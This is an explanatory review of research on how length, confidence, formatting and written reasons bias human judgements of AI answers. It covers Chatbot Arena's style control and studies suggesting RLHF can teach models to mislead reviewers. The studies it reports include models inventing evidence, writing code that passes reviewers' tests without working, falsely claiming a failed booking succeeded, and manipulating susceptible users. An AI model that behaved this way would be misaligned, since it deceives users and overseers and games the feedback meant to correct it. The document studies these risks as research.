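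A separate check suggests that general impressions affected the crowdworkers' judgements of fact. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different request. These texts were irrelevant but no less accurate, yet the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request.

The models in that study are now old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The researchers varied whether the answer was correct and, for most participants, whether it came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a phrase. They did not present the study as a test of persuasion theory, but it varied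 a cue (stated confidence) and the substance (correctness) independently, as the 1981 exam study did.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They also rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62. Stated confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and high confidence raised ratings of correct and incorrect answers by similar amounts. Some of the incorrect answers contained basic errors, such as recommending watering a snake plant every day or calculating acceleration by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing.

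Both effects are small. Participants had no decision to make, so they had little reason to look closely. The medical questions came closest to raising the stakes. People rated medical answers as less accurate overall, but the difference between their ratings of right and wrong answers did not change significantly. This may be partly because a drug dosage is harder for most people to check than a watering schedule.

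Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about what a confidence label would mean to them. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was correct. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

### When the model says it is unsure

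If confident wording makes people less careful, one remedy is to have the model express uncertainty. But people may then reject correct answers too. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant, and half of these answers were wrong. For some groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

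First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the accuracy of people's final answers from 64% to 73%. General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People who had no AI answers were right 74% of the time, but the AI in this study was wrong on half the questions, which is unusually often.

Kim and colleagues also estimated results separately for right and wrong AI answers. Applying the formula for d′ to their estimates gives the last column here:

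| | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| General group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| General group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

In the first-person group, a hedge made people less likely to accept an answer but barely changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones. In the general group, hedges lowered acceptance of right answers by nearly 12 percentage points. Because the hedges were added at random, they could help people tell right answers from wrong ones only by prompting them to check. People reported searching the internet for 34% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of unhedged ones.

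Yet the first-person group was better at judging even the unhedged answers than the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing occasional doubt may have made people more careful in general. This explanation is tentative because the study used only four wrong answers and Kim and colleagues did not plan this part of the analysis in advance.

First-person wording might also make unjustified confidence more persuasive. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) and suggest that developers may want to avoid first-person statements of confidence.

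A hedge should help more if it appears only when the model is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares hedges placed by someone who knows the right answer with hedges based on the model's uncertainty. The first kind appeared on 36 wrong turns and no correct ones. They helped people tell correct turns from wrong ones, and the fall in acceptance of correct turns, from 79% to 74%, was not statistically significant. Hedges based on the model's uncertainty appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. With these hedges, acceptance fell by about 16 percentage points on the hedged wrong turns and 18 points on all correct turns. Neither drop was statistically significant, and people were no better at telling correct turns from wrong ones than they were without hedges.

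In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found that showing people an AI's uncertainty did not reliably improve their accuracy, even when it was broken down by reasoning step or word. They gave 192 people medical answers from GPT-4o mini with one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, coloured highlighting of uncertain words, or no uncertainty information. Highlighting words increased agreement with the AI. Scoring the steps made people less likely to search the internet or check the links, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

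The 2024 finding that wording affects reliance has held up. Whether hedges help people judge answers better depends on how well the hedges match the model's errors, and on whether people respond by checking the answers.

### Ease of reading

Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily a person can take something in, which is separate from how long or confident it is. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true, although the content was the same.

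Difficult words can also lower readers' opinion of a writer. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Daniel Oppenheimer replaced words in student essays with longer synonyms, and readers rated the writers as less intelligent. Hosking and colleagues expected complex language to make AI text seem more knowledgeable and therefore more accurate, but crowdworkers marked factual errors at similar rates in simple and complex texts (5.1% and 4.4%). This result is weaker evidence about fluency because the models wrote new text in each style, which changed the content as well as the wording.

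If people accept a claim more readily when it is easy to read, making it harder to read might make them stop and think. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007), in *Overcoming Intuition*, gave 40 Princeton students three problems with tempting wrong answers. Of the students who read the problems in a clear font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a font that was hard to read.

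The result became well known but did not replicate. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) combined the original data with 16 replication attempts and found no effect on how many problems people solved. Hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that people used the extra time to reason.

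## Chatbot Arena: removing the effect of style from human votes

A preference for long answers matters more when thousands of people's votes decide which AI model looks best. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, has ranked models this way since 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation should not sway the choice (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

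Voters see how long each answer is and whether it has headings, bullet points and bold text. The Arena has no answer key, so its votes measure which answers people prefer, not how often people approve wrong ones.

### How votes become scores

The Arena cannot simply count wins, because a model that happened to face weak opponents would look too good. Instead it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors that meet in pairs. Each AI model has a strength, β, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

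P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives each model a 50% chance, a gap of 0.4 gives the stronger one about 60%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. The Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into the scores on its leaderboard. One of the reasons the Arena's *FAQ* gives for choosing this method is that analysts can easily add other features to it.

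### Adding style to the formula

LMSYS, the research group that launched the site, made use of this in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates what people's preferences would be if the compared answers had the same style. The formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + ...)

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one style feature. Each γ is a style coefficient, which measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning votes and is the same for every model. LMSYS used four features: the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, the difference is:

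z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens give a z of 1/3 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. LMSYS then normalises again so that the coefficients for different features are comparable.

This invented example skips that last step. Model A writes 600 tokens and model B writes 300, so z is 300/900, or 1/3. If the length coefficient is 1.2, length adds 0.4 to A's side of the formula. The table shows the result if the models are equally strong and if B is slightly stronger.

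| | Strength gap (A − B) | Length effect | A's share of votes | A's share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong | 0 | 0.4 | 60% | 50% |
| B slightly stronger | −0.3 | 0.4 | 52% | 43% |

The plain Bradley-Terry model would rank A first in both cases. Style control sets the length difference to zero, which produces a tie in the first case and puts B ahead in the second.

The regression can separate strength from length only if the votes are varied enough. If A always wrote twice as much as B and neither faced any other opponent, it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether A was stronger or voters just liked long answers. With many models and requests, a model's answer is sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter, so the regression can compare the model's results in each case.

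### What changed in August 2024

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. These are on the normalised scale, so they are not comparable with the invented 1.2. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against an equally strong model. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists probably came from the length of the answers containing them.

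The adjustment changed the ranking of well-known models of the time. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | Rank on all requests | Rank on hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
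| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and why Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. The style-adjusted ranking fits that experience better. This somewhat supports the method, but users' general impressions are not an independent measure of correctness.

### A test with AI judges

A better check is to change a model's style and see whether its adjusted score stays the same. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this for AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo, rather than a person, compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. The paper's correction also uses a logistic regression with a length term. It sets this term to zero to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

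They prompted the same models to answer in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible. The instruction does not change a model's knowledge, so a score that measures substance should hardly change. Before the correction, the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when it was concise and 64.3% when it was verbose. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The remaining difference is not necessarily bias, since a concise answer may leave out something useful.

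The correction also brought the benchmark's ranking closer to the Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = .07). The correlation probably rose because the AI judge favoured long answers even more than Arena voters do. In the data for *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the answers Arena voters preferred were on average 20% longer than the ones they rejected, while the answers AlpacaEval's judge preferred were 36% longer. The two sets of answers were different, so the comparison is rough.

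Developers could also exploit a length correction, for example by having a model cut off its answers whenever it cannot handle a question. The model would lose those comparisons, but the regression may attribute the losses to length and raise the model's adjusted score. Dubois and colleagues therefore limited the size of the length effect, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

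### Llama 4 Maverick and the sentiment control

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and promoted the high Arena ranking of its Maverick model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model in second place was an experimental chat version of Maverick, not the standard one. It dropped to fifth with style control on.

The Arena then published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced a change in its policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). The standard version of Maverick ranked 32nd when the Arena added it.

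Style control lowered the experimental version by three places, while the standard version ranked thirty places below the experimental version's original rank. Some of that gap may reflect differences in usefulness between the two models. The Decoder notes that scores often differ only slightly, so ranks can exaggerate the gap. But style control adjusts only for the features that analysts include in the regression, and the original four did not include emojis or an enthusiastic tone.

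Later that month, Arena added both, in a post called *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* An AI model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, without considering what the user had written. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. After the new adjustment, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

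Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, with 54% of votes. The Arena attributes this to some users asking a chatbot to insult them as a joke. In those conversations, adjusting for tone removes some of the credit an answer deserves for doing what the user asked.

### The Arena's practice in 2026

The Arena still publishes rankings with and without style control for text, images that users upload, documents and web search. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an outside tracker, lists the style-controlled text ranking from late October 2026 as the default view. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard has defaulted to the plain Bradley-Terry model since August 2025, because style affects votes differently there and the Arena wanted to study those effects first.

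Analysts have used the same method against other biases. In 2026 the Arena began turning some ordinary conversations with a single model into comparisons between two. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. In May the Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

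Adjusting the scores would not stop a company from submitting a specially tuned model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, therefore requires developers who preview a model on the site to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Developers may still test several variants anonymously before releasing one, which gives them a chance to learn what voters like.

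In June 2026 the Arena also launched a leaderboard for AI agents that uses more than preference votes. It tracks signs of success or failure during real work, such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. An index added in October measures unauthorised actions and false claims of finishing a task. Polish should influence some of these measures less than it influences a vote between two answers. But users will not express disapproval of an error they do not notice, so measures that rely on their reactions can still miss well-presented mistakes.

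### What the adjustment cannot settle

The Arena's analysis is observational and did not randomise answer length, so length may be associated with winning because voters like length or because better answers tend to be longer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question on which a model writes out its steps, which makes the answer longer and may also make it more accurate. If voters reward the accuracy, the regression may still attribute some of their votes to length, and style control will then remove part of the score the model earned for accuracy.

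Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a second leaderboard with the same problem. People compare two answers in the middle of their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. People also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought.

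Scale AI adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. When it adjusted for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second place to seventh. But it also found that the reasoning versions of Claude did better than the faster ones on difficult requests. Some of the slow answers probably deserved to win, and adjusting for loading time doesn't separate these from answers that only seemed more thorough.

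Someone also has to choose which features to include. Zhang and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had retrained to reduce several known biases in its judgements of AI answers. The retraining had not dealt with formatting, and the model preferred answers with lists to the same answers without them 84% of the time, up from 68.5% for the model it was based on.

Even a perfect adjustment would correct only the ranking. Voters would still see the longer answer, and votes for confident mistakes would remain in the data. This matters if developers train models on the votes, because a small amount of biased data can have a large effect on a model. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict preferences, first using data with no lists. When they added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list, equal to 0.7% of the original data, the model's preference for lists rose from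 51% to 77.5%.

For the same reason, style control does not increase anyone's sensitivity (their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones). Someone who approves a medical summary or a command that deletes files makes a single decision, which takes effect before anyone could average it with thousands of others. Helping that person requires changing what they see or what they rate.

### Rewriting answers and matching their length

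Software could rewrite every output in the same plain style before a reviewer reads it. Zhang and colleagues tested a limited version of this. They removed one feature from answers that had it and left the rest unchanged, making 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%.

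Only the format differed in this experiment, so it is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Arena's votes. But the judges were all AI models. Zhang and colleagues' evidence about people came from Arena votes, in which better formatting may go with better content. In those votes, people favoured longer answers, bold text and lists, but generally less strongly than GPT-4 did, and they did not share its preference for emojis. The results for GPT-4 are therefore a poor guide to how much plain formatting would help a human reviewer.

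Rewriting software may also drop a qualification or introduce an error, and the reviewer would then approve a different text from the one the user receives. It could remove formatting that helps people check substance, such as a table that puts two drug doses side by side. If it made every sentence equally plain, it would also remove expressions of doubt, which can help reviewers when those expressions match the model's internal confidence. Deleting emojis and decorative bold text is safer than rewriting whole sentences.

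Another option is to compare only answers of similar length. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this achieves. It audits a dataset in which people watched a video and chose the better of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. The researchers tried to predict these choices with a simple formula based only on the length of each description and which AI system had written it. The formula scored 65.8 on a scale where random guessing scores about 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. A much larger AI model that received the descriptions, video frames and sound scored 66.8.

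Yang and colleagues then kept only the 310 pairs, out of 1,625, whose lengths differed by less than 15%. Length alone no longer helped predict people's choices, but the formula still scored 64.4 because its inputs also included which system had written each description. The larger model was not given this information, but the system could be inferred from the wording. A simple program using only the words could identify which of seven systems had written a description 99.5% of the time.

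The audit shows that matching length leaves many other stylistic differences in place, but it does not prove that people chose by style. Some systems may have described the videos more accurately, and careful viewers would then have preferred them too. Yang and colleagues recommend also balancing the pairs so that no system wins more often than its opponent, and having several people judge each pair. Matching length is harder outside a dataset, because an editor who shortens or pads an answer may change its substance.

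### Scoring accuracy separately

An organisation can leave the answers unchanged and have reviewers score accuracy separately from readability, completeness and tone. A single vote combines all four, so a reviewer can prefer a well-written answer without having decided whether it is true.

Wu and Aji (2023), in an earlier paper also titled *Style Over Substance*, tested this by having crowdworkers, experts and AI models compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Zhang and colleagues note that judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above ones that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then collected ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculated a separate ranking for each. This improved the AI models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations.

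Other data on AI judges show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in a dataset where GPT-4 scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately and the scores were then averaged. The preferred answers in that dataset were 13% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 36% in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gave only an overall preference. The datasets differ in other ways, so separate scoring may not explain all of the difference.

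Crowdworkers benefited less, probably because a separate question directs their attention to accuracy without giving them the knowledge or time to judge it. Hosking and colleagues also asked crowdworkers a separate question about factual errors, and an assertive tone still influenced their answers.

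## Training on human approval: the dispute over whether models learn to mislead reviewers

If the raters in RLHF approve answers that look right, training can make answers more convincing without making them more correct, and the next round of answers will be harder to judge.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on human approval learn to mislead reviewers. After RLHF, their models were better at convincing human reviewers but no better at the tasks. Other researchers have since found serious problems in how Wen and colleagues trained some of the models, so the cause of the result is now in dispute.

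### Correctness, human ratings and the learned reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three measures of an output. True correctness is what the developer wants, such as a program that works on every valid input. A human rating records whether a person thinks the output is correct, often after a quick look. The learned reward is the reward model's prediction of that rating; the reward model is a second model used in RLHF. RLHF raises the learned reward, which improves correctness only to the extent that the two are correlated.

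Suppose, in an invented case, that raters approve answers at these rates:

| | Plain argument | Polished argument |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong answer | 40% | 65% |

A model that is right half the time and argues plainly gets 55% approval. If it learns to write polished arguments, its approval rises to 75% with no change in accuracy. Raising its accuracy to 70% while keeping the plain arguments would bring approval to only 61%. Accuracy still helps a model with polished arguments, which would get 85% approval if it were always right. But training can encourage accuracy only if the model can find the right answer and the reward model can identify it.

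A flaw that exists only in the reward is often easy to notice. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model, trained on an automatic score, that produced barely readable summaries, which a person would reject at a glance. But if the reward model has learned a weakness from human raters, a developer who spot-checks the outputs may share it.

Wen and colleagues call the result unintended sophistry, meaning that a model becomes better at persuading people of wrong answers without its developers intending it. Earlier researchers had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for example by training them to write code with hidden flaws.

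### The tasks and the reviewers

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34. Both tasks used small models with about 7 billion parameters.

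Wen and colleagues trained the story model once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about story questions, and once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated a shortcut they had seen in a pilot study, where reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing these tests correlated with reviewers' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

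The story reviewers were 35 native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The program reviewers were ten university students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

The reviewers had a financial incentive to be accurate. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a story question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, a fully confident reviewer earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. Wen and colleagues had dropped candidates who did badly in a practice round, including some who simply agreed with the model. The remaining reviewers judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and none saw the same question twice.

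### Reviewers' verdicts before and after RLHF

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, Arena-based reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | little | −1.8 points | little |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

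The false approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the increase.

More lenient reviewers would have approved more right outputs as well as more wrong ones. The increases in approval and error allow a rough check of whether this happened. If correctness did not change, wrong approvals rose by half the sum of the two increases, and wrong rejections rose by half the difference between them. For programs, this gives about 14 more wrong approvals per 100 outputs and almost no change in wrong rejections, so nearly all the additional approvals went to programs that did not work. With the task-specific reward for stories, reviewers approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected about 5 more right ones.

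The reviewers had therefore lost sensitivity. On story questions with the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

Reviewers spent at least as much time after RLHF as before, so carelessness does not explain the decline. Story reviewers used the full three minutes in both cases. Program reviewers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers made more errors after RLHF, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people don't explain the decline either.

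### What made the wrong answers convincing

The story model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its earlier inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case after training, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the reviewer cited them as a reason to agree. It also quoted real passages selectively. Its arguments became more consistent, whereas before RLHF it sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

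Some of these reviewers weighed the evidence in front of them, as the central route requires, rather than responding only to length or tone. But that evidence was false or incomplete, and they had little time to compare it with the story.

Wrong programs also became harder to catch after RLHF. They often passed all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, while wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first one. The later programs were not necessarily closer to working. In one example, the later program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier one 58.3%, yet only the later one got past the reviewer. The later programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Reviewers who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests, which the programs had become good at passing.

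For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had reviewers judge 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards. This supports their view that the models learned to mislead because of what the reward left out, not because reinforcement learning always has this effect.

They also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Their probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

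### The cut stories

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had planned to build on this work, published a critique of it, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but object that Wen and colleagues did not use the standard RLHF process they claimed to study.

The critics became suspicious when they reran the training and the story model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then found that the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, and it judged 88.6% of the cut stories in the training set insufficient. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it answered 95% of those questions correctly when it had the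 full story.

The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. Training could therefore improve little except persuasiveness, because the model usually had too little information to determine the correct answer and the reward model could not identify it.

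The critics then fixed the setting that used the Arena-based reward. They gave both models the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not process such long texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

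In a further run, the critics kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But the pattern they call reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises while correctness falls, did not appear. This undercuts their claim that the cut stories and the uninformed reward model were entirely responsible for the pattern, since this run had both. The newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, because it excludes a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, even though reviewers would approve more of that model's mistakes.

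The programming experiment has weaker versions of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics did not retrain this model, and they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### The authors' response

The critics published their post with a reply from Wen and colleagues, who describe the work as a model organism. In AI safety, this means a model that researchers build with a particular flaw to study it. Wen and colleagues say they designed the reward to be flawed but never prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people. They argue that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may do it too. They withheld the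 story from the reward model to represent human raters who have no time to check a long text.

The last point has some merit. A 5,000-token story takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so a rater with three minutes cannot read all of it. But the rater can still look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Judges in the earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent also had a tool that verified quotations. And raters' lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer the question. The critics add that the original paper mentioned neither the cut stories nor the missing text, so its readers could not take them into account.

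### What remains of the finding

The critics did not repeat the human study, and nothing they found casts doubt on the reviewers' verdicts. Reviewers with a financial reason to be accurate approved far more wrong outputs from the trained models, and that finding holds regardless of how the models came to produce those outputs.

The evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead reviewers is now much weaker. Before the critique appeared, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning, cited the experiment as evidence of a "performance illusion" inherent in standard RLHF. The story results support only a narrower claim, that training favours persuasion when the model cannot find the truth and the reward cannot detect it. The programming result is better supported, but its reward was based on two easy tests instead of a model of human ratings, so it is most relevant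 to developers who reward code for passing a few simple checks.

Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers find the repaired model's remaining mistakes more convincing. Its higher accuracy does not rule this out. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the repaired run, while the false approval rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, reviewers would approve about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers instead of 24. The total would fall because the model made fewer mistakes, even though reviewers missed a larger share of them.

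The study also cannot show whether reviewers with more time would have caught the errors, because every reviewer worked under a time limit. Testing this would require varying the limit.

### Training on users' reactions

Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid raters from a product's ordinary users, and consider the danger better established for users. Developers get users' thumbs-up ratings for free, but users may reward a chatbot for agreeing with them and often react before they can see whether its advice was any good. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes research suggesting that some kinds of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, grow stronger after RLHF because the ratings favour agreement.

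In an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a small chatbot on approval from simulated users, played by another AI model. In one scenario, the user asked for a restaurant booking, and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. The trained chatbot said it had booked the table, which earned immediate approval. The user could not have detected the lie by reading the message closely, and would have needed to see the error or wait for the restaurant's confirmation before giving a rating.

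When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful responses, the chatbot could also learn to recognise them, respond harmfully to them and behave well with everyone else. A developer who sampled a few conversations would probably miss this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using AI judges to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation.

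The models did not mislead any real people in these experiments, and the researchers chose scenarios where they expected problems. So the results are evidence of what training can produce when some users reward harmful answers, but not of how often real users reward them.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in public use, provides evidence from real users. The developers trained models to predict when a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. At first these predictions looked useful because they largely agreed with the existing reward model. But users tended to ignore a chatbot's clarifying questions and reward the final answer, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Users also often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and goodbyes, so the predictor also favoured flattery.

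Some of the cues had nothing to do with the latest answer. Some kinds of conversation got more positive ratings, so a predictor could score well by recognising a romantic role-play, for example. Predictors also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier. After an unsuccessful trial, the developers stopped using the predictions as a direct training target and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

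## Written explanations: an experiment in screening health innovations

An AI system that gives its reasons seems easier to oversee than one that gives only an answer, because a reviewer can check the reasoning for mistakes. Khanna, Wang and colleagues point out in *AI Transparency Paradox* that regulators in Europe, the United States and China have asked for transparency partly on this assumption.

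A language model produces both its recommendation and its rationale by predicting text, so it can write a plausible rationale for a bad recommendation. The rationale is not a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether such rationales improve people's decisions or only make people more willing to agree with the model.

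### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

The experiment took place at MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators screened 48 real proposals submitted to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. They made 3,002 decisions on whether a proposal met a minimum standard and should go on to the next stage. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, 72 of the evaluators counted as experts because they were affiliated with MIT Solve as employees, financial sponsors or reviewers. The other 156 were community screeners with no such affiliation.

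Screeners assessed proposals without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, or with that recommendation and written reasons for it. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these three conditions and chose the proposals at random.

Nobody could know which proposals would improve health, so the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with those of four human experts. The consultancy Okoone describes the results of the latest version in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Screeners who did not see GPT-4's recommendation made the same decision as it did 54% of the time. Agreement was about 75% among those who saw the recommendation, whether or not they also saw reasons.

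*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that GPT-4's recommendations brought screeners' decisions closer to the experts' when shown alone, but not when shown with reasons. The reasons had the most influence when GPT-4 recommended rejection. They led screeners to advance fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but also to reject substantially more that the experts would have advanced. Screeners also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly overruling the AI.

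With written reasons, the screeners rejected more proposals because they were less critical of GPT-4's recommendations to reject. Someone looking only at the number of rejections might conclude that the reasons had made the screeners more demanding. The overall agreement rate would not have revealed the change either, since it was about the same with and without reasons.

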